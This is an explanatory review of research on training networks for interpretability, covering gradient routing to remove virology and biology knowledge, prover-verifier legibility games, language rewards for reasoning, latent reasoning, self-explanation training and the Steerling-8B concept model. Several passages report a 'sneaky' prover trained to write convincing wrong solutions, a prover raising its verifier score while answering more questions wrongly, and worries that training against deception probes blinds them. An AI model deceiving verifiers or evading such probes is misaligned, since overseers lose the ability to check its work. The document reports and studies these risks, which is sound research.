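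A modularity penalty can produce structure that matches the separate parts of a task. Liu and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, each depending on a different pair of the four inputs. It split into two parallel modules, one for each output. Performance fell modestly on most tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013.

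The three modules shown side by side in the diagram for modular addition do not seem to do independent jobs. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but if each could usually find the answer alone, the remaining two should still have produced it. It seems more likely that each module supplies partial evidence and the answer comes only from their sum.

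The embeddings formed circles in two of the modules. Earlier studies had found such circles in ordinary networks, but needed statistical analysis to find the right directions. With the wiring penalty, the circles lined up with individual neurons, so the penalty seems to have changed how the network encoded them.

The exact diagram depends partly on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights left the modules in mostly the same places but changed the connections from the second layer to the output. Liu and colleagues tested only small networks and don't know whether the method would work on large ones.

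### Modular weights, shared circuits

If modular weights reliably indicated separate functions, any change that made the weights more modular should also make the circuits for different classes smaller or less shared. Siyu Zhang tests this in *Sparse but Not Simpler* with DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang deleted 70 or 90 per cent of the trained model's weights, then fine-tuned it to recover accuracy. The model was not trained for modularity.

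The "modularity gap" in the table is the average cut of shuffled copies minus the cut of the real network, calculated the same way as the 0.38 in the small example. The shared core consists of nodes that appear in at least 90 per cent of the class circuits. Neuron selectivity measures how well the most important neurons for a class distinguish that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

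| | Original | Fine-tuned, not pruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size (share of nodes) | 15.0% | – | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Shared core relative to circuit size | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| Neuron selectivity | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The gap in modularity between the network and its shuffled versions doubled at 70 per cent sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90, but the circuits for 100 classes grew slightly and overlapped as much as before. Most of the added modularity came from the positions of the deleted weights. When the shuffles kept the zeros in place, the gap at 70 per cent was only 0.33.

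Pruning removed weights throughout the network, so the pruned circuits looked much simpler by weight count, with about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original's. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller than in the original.

A circuit can be smaller just because it reproduces its model less well. To compare circuits fairly, Zhang measured how often each one agreed with its own model's decisions, corrected for chance, and trimmed the circuits for each class until they all reached the same level of agreement. For the American alligator class, this cut the original model's circuit from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of the nodes. Zhang also limited the rescaling by normalisation that had distorted Drori's learned circuits. Without that limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than the original model's.

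Zhang found support for the circuits themselves in a separate test, which pruned the model without fine-tuning it and then restored some of the deleted weights. Restoring those inside a class's own circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage across classes, while restoring the same number from other classes' circuits or random nodes undid at most 42 per cent.

The second column of the table is the control, a model that was fine-tuned but not pruned. Fine-tuning alone raised the model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 and reduced neuron selectivity from 0.853 to 0.773. The 70 per cent pruned model had a selectivity of 0.791, which is lower than the original's but slightly higher than the control's, so pruning does not explain the drop. In a comparison of just these three models, fine-tuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58.

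These results show that modular weights aren't evidence of separate functions, but they don't rule out that a modularity penalty could produce them. The pruning methods ignored classes and cut weights from an existing computation. Zhang suggests that a constraint applied throughout training might organise the computation differently, as the smaller circuits in weight-sparse language models seem to indicate. Even then, the constraint may have to be severe. In a study Zhang cites, the built-in modules of toy networks specialised only when there were almost no connections between them.

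### Deciding which part learns from which data

Gradient routing doesn't rely on structure to produce function. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, label some of the training data and decide in advance which part of the network may learn from it. For each example, a mask *m* determines where the gradient can pass:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(a)$$

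The activation *a* is the same whatever the mask, so the whole network contributes to the prediction. But where *m* is zero, the stop-gradient sg blocks the gradient. The loss doesn't change, and nothing pushes the weights between parts toward zero, so a network trained this way can have separate functions while its parts remain strongly connected.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compressed images of digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest, and penalized large activations. They then trained separate decoders to reconstruct every digit from only one half of the encoding, without letting those decoders change it. From the second half, a decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. Because the decoder was nonlinear, its failure on 0 to 4 is better evidence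 of missing information than a failed linear probe would be.

Researchers trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text. They then tried to restore its virology knowledge by retraining it on two virology examples. The table shows the rise in prediction loss.

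| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The last column shows a selective loss of virology that extended well beyond the routed words. Cloud and colleagues call this spread "absorption". Once a region has learned something useful about a subject, the network also uses it on related unlabelled text, so there is less training pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. In the middle column, deletion alone hurt performance on general text more than on virology, so the neurons evidently served other functions too, and the separation appeared only after the repair.

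Routing can also separate behaviours. In a small grid world, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two expert modules, one for reaching diamonds and one for reaching ghosts. They had labels showing which it had reached for only some episodes, and in those they let only the matching module learn. When they ran the agent with the diamond module alone, it headed for diamonds even where they had no labels. With labels for 5 per cent of squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

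### Making the separation clean

Strictly dividing neurons by training data can harm a model. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports an experiment in which text that appeared repeatedly in training could update only one set of neurons, and all other text could update only a second set. The model performed worse than a standard one even with both sets intact, and removing the first set did more damage the longer the model had trained. The paper's explanation is that some neurons need to learn from all the data to pick up general features.

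In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the model in a way meant to limit the damage from later deleting the dedicated part. On some of the general text, they set that part to zero so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text about the target subject updates only the dedicated part, and the remaining text trains the whole model normally.

They tested this on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text. This leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish also updated the dedicated part most strongly in relative terms, as absorption predicts.

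Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia so that its biology knowledge would be confined to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons in each block. After they deleted that part, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model that had never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350, while one whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training needed only 50. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was in the deleted part. The method needed 5 to 6 per cent more compute to reach the same performance on general text. Shilov and colleagues regard these small models as a proof of concept.

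Routing is less effective once a model has learned the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds new, removable experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model and applies a similar masking rule. With masking alone, the retained parts scored 68.4 per cent on biology knowledge. Adding two mechanisms, one that makes the original experts forget biology and one that steers biology toward the new experts, reduced the score only to 64.3 per cent. The mask can keep the original experts from learning more biology, but it doesn't remove what they learned earlier.

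## What does training for legible text do to the reasoning behind it?

Rewarding a language model for writing reasoning that people can follow constrains the model less than rewarding a readable internal state, because the reward depends only on the text. The computation behind the text may also become clearer, but the reward doesn't require it.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) uses an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A model writes that Shawna is 9 and then that her father is 45. It might have computed the 45 from the 9 it had just written, or it might have worked out 45 before writing anything. The text would look the same in either case.

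Write *x* for the problem, *z* for the written reasoning and *y* for the answer. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

A reward for legible text directly trains the first factor, the probability that the model writes a given piece of reasoning. The text affects the answer only if the second factor depends on *z*. To check, a researcher can change the 9 to an 8 and let the model continue. If it answers 40, it is using the text. If it still answers 45, it either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way.

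Rewarding a model only for how legible its text is changes weights in every layer, because every layer affects which words the model is likely to produce. But if two models are equally likely to produce any given text, they get the same average reward, no matter how much their internal computations differ.

### Solutions that a small model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used models from the GPT-4 family, which are far weaker than current ones. They first trained a model on grade-school maths, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly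 optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large "prover" and a small "verifier", which typically had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
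2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to convince the verifier. Half the time its instructions are to be "helpful", and it should write convincing correct solutions. The other half, they are to be "sneaky", and it should write convincing incorrect ones.

Both models return to their starting weights before the next round. Only the solutions carry over, so the ones that one verifier misjudged become training data for the next.

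Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. The helpful prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average therefore gets −0.5, while a correct one that scores below average gets −1. The rule prioritizes convincing the verifier over being right. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

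By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved more problems. But it gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the model trained for correctness alone. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

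These results all concern the text and its readers. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as being able to check whether a solution is right, regardless of how the model reasoned. By that definition, the game could succeed completely without making the model's computation any clearer.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy from training for legibility by using separate models. They train a solver only to be correct, freeze it, and train a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and 56.9 per cent of the rewritten solutions were correct. In the same set-up, a single model trained with the ordinary game got only 22.3 per cent right. Kim and Lee suspect this gap arose partly because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations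 easier to check.

The translator is called "faithful" only in the sense that its final answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time. It can reach that answer by different steps. The solver produces its answer before the translator starts, so the readable text has no effect on that answer, and the solver's internal states are no clearer than before.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

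A cheaper way to make reasoning more readable is to keep it in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers in a set format. Its reasoning occasionally mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company added another reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

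The effect of this reward depends on how hard the problem is. The training method samples 16 solutions to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose it sampled only four. If all four were correct, but two were entirely in English and two were 90 per cent English, the normalised rewards would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. They would be the same if all four were entirely in English but only two were correct. So on easy problems, a few foreign words can affect training as much as a wrong answer does on harder ones.

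*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward made the model slightly worse. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the language reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English.

These comparisons of test scores can't show what happened inside the models. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on hidden states. They applied the output heads of several reasoning models to earlier layers and counted the scripts of the resulting words. The mix of scripts inside the models closely matched the mix in the written reasoning. This suggests that language mixing reflects something about the computation, though a state about to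 produce an English word should decode to English in the last few layers anyway.

Wang and colleagues didn't compare a model trained with a language reward to one trained without it. That comparison could show whether the reward changes the language of the middle layers or only adds a translation near the final layers. A late translation is plausible, because earlier studies they cite found that models relied on English internally while working in other languages.

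Researchers also changed the text directly, by blocking every character outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. On logic puzzles in Hindi, accuracy rose by 44 to 115 per cent when the models had to reason in Latin script, and it was lowest when they had to use Hindi script. The restriction acts only on the written words, so the text must have affected the answers. The results also suggest that a language reward may do more harm in languages that were rare in the training data.

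### Steps without words

Some models reason without writing anything. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. This is faster than writing, but nobody can read the resulting states, called latents. Training can also collapse. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Coconut model's accuracy fell to 12.5 per cent when the number of latents was raised to five. The latents had become nearly identical and mostly encoded numbers, with little information about which operation to perform on them.

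SIM-CoT attaches a decoder during training that must write out each step from its latent. If *z*ₖ is the *k*-th latent and *s*ₖ is the text of the *k*-th step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_k -\log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term's gradient passes through the latent into the model. The decoder doesn't receive the problem as input, so if the step is 12 × 3 = 36, the latent has to encode the 12, the 3 and the multiplication. After training, the model runs without the decoder.

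The table shows the percentage of grade-school maths problems solved. CODI, another method for reasoning in latents, trains the latents to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps.

| Model and method | Latents alone | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
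| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Wei and colleagues measured the average distance between latent hidden states. It was 4.21 in the collapsed model, 28.34 in a working model with five latents and 32.81 with SIM-CoT. The latents therefore stayed distinct with SIM-CoT, but distance doesn't show what they encode. To find that out, they read the latents with the decoder from training, which may have adapted to these particular latents, as RECAP's heads can adapt to their model. A newly trained decoder would be a better test.

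The choice of decoder also affected the model's accuracy. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7 to 56.1 per cent, but one with 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.0. Wei and colleagues suspect that the larger decoder's representations didn't fit the smaller model's.

Unlike the facts that RECAP's heads read, the latents are inputs to the rest of the computation. The higher accuracy suggests that the model uses them, but part of the gain may come from more stable training. Even if the model does use them, it may not use each latent for the step that the decoder writes. One could test this by replacing the latent for 12 × 3 with one for 12 × 4 and checking whether the later steps and the answer change to match.

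### Training a model to explain itself

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to describe their own behaviour, then tested whether the descriptions and the behaviour came from the same internal states. In their main task, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model must describe how its answer would change without the hint. A program finds the right explanation by running the model with and without the hint. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the right explanation is that the answer would change to B.

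The difficulty is that training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, which makes the explanations in the training data out of date. Guo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_{\mathcal{M}}(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal{M}_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal{M}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

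Here *q* is a request for an explanation, *e* is the explanation computed from the original model 𝓜₀, and KL measures how much the new model's answers differ from the original's.

The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, and the model's explanations changed along with its behaviour. On the hint task, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 88 per cent of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5 per cent, although all its training labels came from the original model. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, the trained model described its own 79 per cent of the time. That figure was 82 per cent on a task about moral judgements and 63 per cent on one about refusals. Without the penalty, the model described its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

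Guo and colleagues trained a second copy of the original model on the first trained model's answers and explanations. The second copy described the first trained model correctly only 78.5 per cent of the time, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to describe.

To look inside, they took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the activation at one layer and one token from the first question's run into the second's, and measured how far the output moved:

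$$\text{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}$$

The score ℓ comes from the model's output. NLD is 0 if the copied activation has no effect and 1 if it fully produces the first question's output. Guo and colleagues measured NLD at many positions, both while the model was answering and while it was explaining. Positions that strongly affected the answer also strongly affected the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89.

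Some correlation is likely in any model, because the request for an explanation contains the original question, and certain tokens in it matter whatever the model has to do. The model trained without the penalty provides a rough baseline, with a correlation of 0.527. The correlation above that baseline is good evidence that training had tied the explanation to the states that produce the answer. This evidence goes further than that for the other kinds of training in this section, because it measures causal effects inside the model. But Guo and colleagues took this measurement only for the hint task, and they describe their account of the mechanism as incomplete.

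It is also unclear when this link forms. Guo and colleagues propose that it forms only if the training labels agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. When they replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect appeared at 70 per cent agreement but not at 60. But it also appeared when all the labels came from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correct explanations agreed with the original model's only 53 per cent of the time. So the amount of agreement can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps another model's errors do less damage than random ones because they follow a pattern.

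The method also requires the model's behaviour to vary. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's stated role, it can learn to output "would not change" every time, much like the heads that always predicted a word was absent.

### Facts and approval

A verifier's score measures a reader's approval, whereas the explanations in *Introspective Coupling* are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of them. In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the helpful and sneaky roles and rewarded the prover only for its score. The prover could then raise its score while getting more answers wrong, and the researchers ended each round once fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. Training new verifiers on these solutions made them harder to fool, and some of the larger ones eventually held out for a whole round. But contractors didn't become significantly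 better at judging the solutions, although the pilot study that measured this had design flaws.

A factual target avoids this problem only for the fact it specifies. DeepSeek's reward depends on the words on the page, not on the reasoning behind them. In SIM-CoT, the steps come from a dataset, so the latents must encode the dataset's method even if the model would have used a different one. The targets in *Introspective Coupling* are facts about the model itself, which may be why the model's explanations ended up connected to its behaviour.

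Rewarding a model when a reader approves of its reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it. Kirchner and colleagues give this risk as one reason to leave the reasoning alone and train a separate translator.

### Should training use interpretability signals?

In 2026, AI safety researchers disagreed over whether developers should train models using scores that probes or other interpretability tools assign to their internal states. Critics want to keep these tools out of training so they can serve as an independent test. If a company trains a model until a deception probe no longer flags it, an auditor can learn little from that probe about whether the model is deceptive.

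Researchers who want to study training on internal signals reply to critics that all training rewards a stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than behaviour. Internal signals might reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it recognised a test. These researchers also doubt that the tools for reading these signals are reliable enough yet to serve as the independent check that critics want to protect.

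They expect the danger to depend on the method. After training against a fixed probe, a newly trained probe might still work. Refitting the probe throughout training seems riskier to them, because it could favour states that are hard for any probe to read. They are most hopeful about signals that steer a model between two solutions it could easily learn, since training then puts little pressure on the model to work around the signal.

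Another proposal requires that the reward not directly train the part of the system that the tool reads. It is modeled on human compassion. Believing that a distant friend is suffering feels bad, so the brain's reward system responds to a belief. On this account, that reward changes what people want, but they keep updating their beliefs according to whether their predictions come true, so the reward doesn't directly corrupt the beliefs that trigger it.

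A language model has no such division, because it uses the same weights for both. Gradient routing might create one, but nobody knows whether a model's desires can be confined to their own parameters without making the model less capable. Even with the division, indirect routes would remain, so the proposal's supporters consider it worth studying but not a solution.

The harm may also depend on how robust the measured features are. If a model benefits from a behaviour and can represent it differently without reasoning any worse, a linear probe for that behaviour is unlikely to keep working under training. A signal is more likely to last if it relies on structure the model can't do without, and if developers use it early, against a behaviour the model doesn't need. The probes that stopped working in Dingeto's story models support the point about linear probes, since the directions they measured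 moved without any pressure to avoid detection.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out the programme of a company that wants to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose the training text solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Goodfire takes the gradient at each token, *g*ₜ, and estimates how much the text would affect each SAE feature from the feature's direction *f* and its activation *a*ₜ:

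$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(f \cdot g_t)$$

Developers could then keep what the model learns about maths and drop the pirate style. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can remove the style and keep the maths, under a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

One example is a reward for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The probe that gives the reward reads a frozen copy of the model, not the model in training. If θ₀ stands for the frozen weights, the reward for a text *z* is

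$$R(z) = \text{probe}\big(h_{\theta_0}(x, z)\big)$$

Training can change the states this probe reads only by changing the text, so the reward is again a reward for text, scored by a probe. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own states. The essay leaves the detailed results to a later paper.

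To keep one test independent of training, Goodfire suggests, hypothetically, using fast tools such as SAEs during training and saving slower, more thorough ones for a final check. Many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent features, so training against one could weaken another. Goodfire is therefore more hopeful about using models trained to answer questions about activations for the final check, because their answers can express more than a list of features.

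## Can a large language model be trained this way, and at what cost?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks or altered a large one only after ordinary training. Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, had a concept layer from the start of pretraining. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest public language model designed to be interpretable.

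Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to concepts a person can understand. The company has a commercial interest in that description. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform built on the model. Plant and Guo also worked on the research paper.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Training a concept layer requires labelling more text with concepts than any team of people could. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, and had a language model give each chunk 10 to 15 short tags. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" in the same group, for example. It then discarded incoherent groups, named the rest with the language model's help, and merged near-duplicates. The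 final list has 33,732 labels, including about 130 for qualities such as tone. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to assign these labels and used it to label the whole corpus of 11 billion chunks.

This last step, running a 0.6-billion-parameter labeller over 1.5 trillion tokens, takes only about 2 per cent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, assuming the usual two operations per parameter for each token.

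The labels are approximate. A language model acting as judge gave the smaller model's labels an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a concept is moderately present in a chunk. The judge had also written the tags, although humans rated earlier steps in the process about 0.4 points higher than it did.

The names themselves did better. In a test of 34 concepts, people saw the words most characteristic of each concept and rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the name of a similar but wrong concept. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, people judged the words too incoherent to form a concept 17 per cent of the time.

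### How a token's score splits

The concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and its output head. It divides the final state *h* into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept has a learned direction *K*ᵢ and an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The second part works the same way, but with 101,196 features that nobody named in advance. The residual ε is what remains after the other two parts are subtracted.

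The output head scores each possible token *y* by multiplying *h* by that token's weights *W*<sub>y</sub> and adding up the results. The score therefore splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

For example, if "goal" has a score of 10, the concept of football might contribute 3, other named concepts 1, unnamed features 5 and the residual 1.

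The split is exact because the layer defines ε as *h* minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to *h*, whatever the concept heads output. One could split the final state of any language model just as exactly using random directions. The exactness therefore doesn't show that the concepts are right, or that they matter much.

It also means the layer is not a strict bottleneck, because *h* reaches the output head unchanged when the residual is included. Anyone who edits a concept's activation has to hold ε fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the edit.

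### Giving the concepts work to do

Training therefore has to make the output head rely on the concepts. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

with all three weights set to 1. The language loss rewards the model for filling in hidden tokens, since Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which generates text by filling in blocks of 64 tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

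The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't indicate which words express the concept. It combines the activations at the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. An activation near 1 at any one token is enough to match a positive label.

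The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed features to match what remains of *h* after subtracting the correct named concepts. The independence loss penalises linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. During pretraining, both losses update only the unnamed head, so they don't pull the transformer's states towards their reconstruction. That pull erased facts from Dingeto's story models.

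Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so the output head can't always depend on it. To limit leakage, training starts by replacing the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones. It reduces the frequency of this replacement to half the time during pretraining, and then to zero during mid-training, a final stage of 150 billion tokens.

The labels had to stay in use for so long because the concept names became less accurate without them. When Madsen and colleagues phased the labels out completely while pretraining a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, it performed just as well on language tasks. But the tokens that each concept's direction favoured matched the concept's name less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. The same concept names can therefore mean quite different things in models that perform equally well.

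### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out, Madsen and colleagues trained next-word predictors and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, at sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. For each compute budget *C*, they estimated the lowest loss that any size could reach, and fitted

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative exponent α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

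| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word predictor | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion model | −0.053 | −0.072 |

They describe the difference as a small, fixed offset in the exponents, and conclude that the loss in performance from interpretability doesn't grow with scale. Taken literally, the steeper exponents would mean that models with the concept layer eventually overtake those without it. Madsen and colleagues instead attribute the steepness to the layer's share of each model's parameters. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the layer takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest one and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steeper.

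This is reasonable evidence that the relative cost shrinks as small models grow, but the evidence for large models is weaker. The compute budgets for the smaller models ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftyfold range, although the paper describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the layer overlapped over only about a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs and has no control model.

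Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from smaller models to predict that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61 nats, and it reached 2.72. That is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, but making up the 0.11-nat difference would take about 1.8 times as much compute at the fitted exponent of −0.072. If the concept layer had wasted the equivalent of half the training compute, an error of this size could hide it.

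### Comparison with other models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Their overall mean was 57.8, so Steerling-8B was about 11 per cent lower in relative terms. It beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average, but it scored 46.4 on a broad test of exam questions, where the newer Llama 3 8B scored 65.4.

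After fine-tuning to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4 per cent. Its score was 26 per cent lower in relative terms, a much larger gap than the one usually quoted.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to causes unrelated to concepts. Its pretraining data contained little maths and code, and a schedule that hid more and more of the text seems to have damaged its general knowledge. Mid-training on better data raised its score on grade-school maths from 14.0 to 44.4 per cent. The concept layer may therefore reduce performance by less than the benchmark gap, or the lower compute may hide some of the reduction.

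Madsen and colleagues isolated the effect of a stricter design by removing the residual at the 1.5-billion-parameter scale, so that everything had to pass through the named and unnamed parts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent. Guessing gives 25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. They kept the residual for this reason. Steerling's concept layer reduces performance only slightly, largely because the residual lets the model bypass it.

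### Four measures, all inside the concept layer

Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability also improves with compute. They used four measures, and predicted Steerling-8B's values from the smaller diffusion models with the layer:

| Measure | What it captures | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Error in predicting the labels of new chunks | 0.002 | 0.002 |
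| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between named and unnamed parts | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of token scores outside the residual | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | Match between a concept's name and the tokens its direction favours, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

None of these measures could be computed for the models without the concept layer, because each needs parts that only the layer provides. The results therefore show that larger concept models score better than smaller ones, but they don't show whether concept models are more readable than ordinary ones. One could use the labelled corpus to test this by fitting new probes for the same concepts to models of the same size with and without the layer, and comparing how well the probes predict.

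Steerling-8B's low concept loss also doesn't establish by itself that the model learned to detect concepts. In a test on new text, the labeller assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A head that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.002. This is the always-absent shortcut from Dingeto's experiments on a larger scale. The fall in concept loss among the smaller models is better evidence that they learned to detect concepts.

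Concept alignment is more informative, because pretraining didn't directly reward it. A concept's direction could only come to favour suitable tokens through the language and concept losses together. However, the judge was again the language model that had helped create the labels, and mid-training added a loss that directly rewarded suitable tokens.

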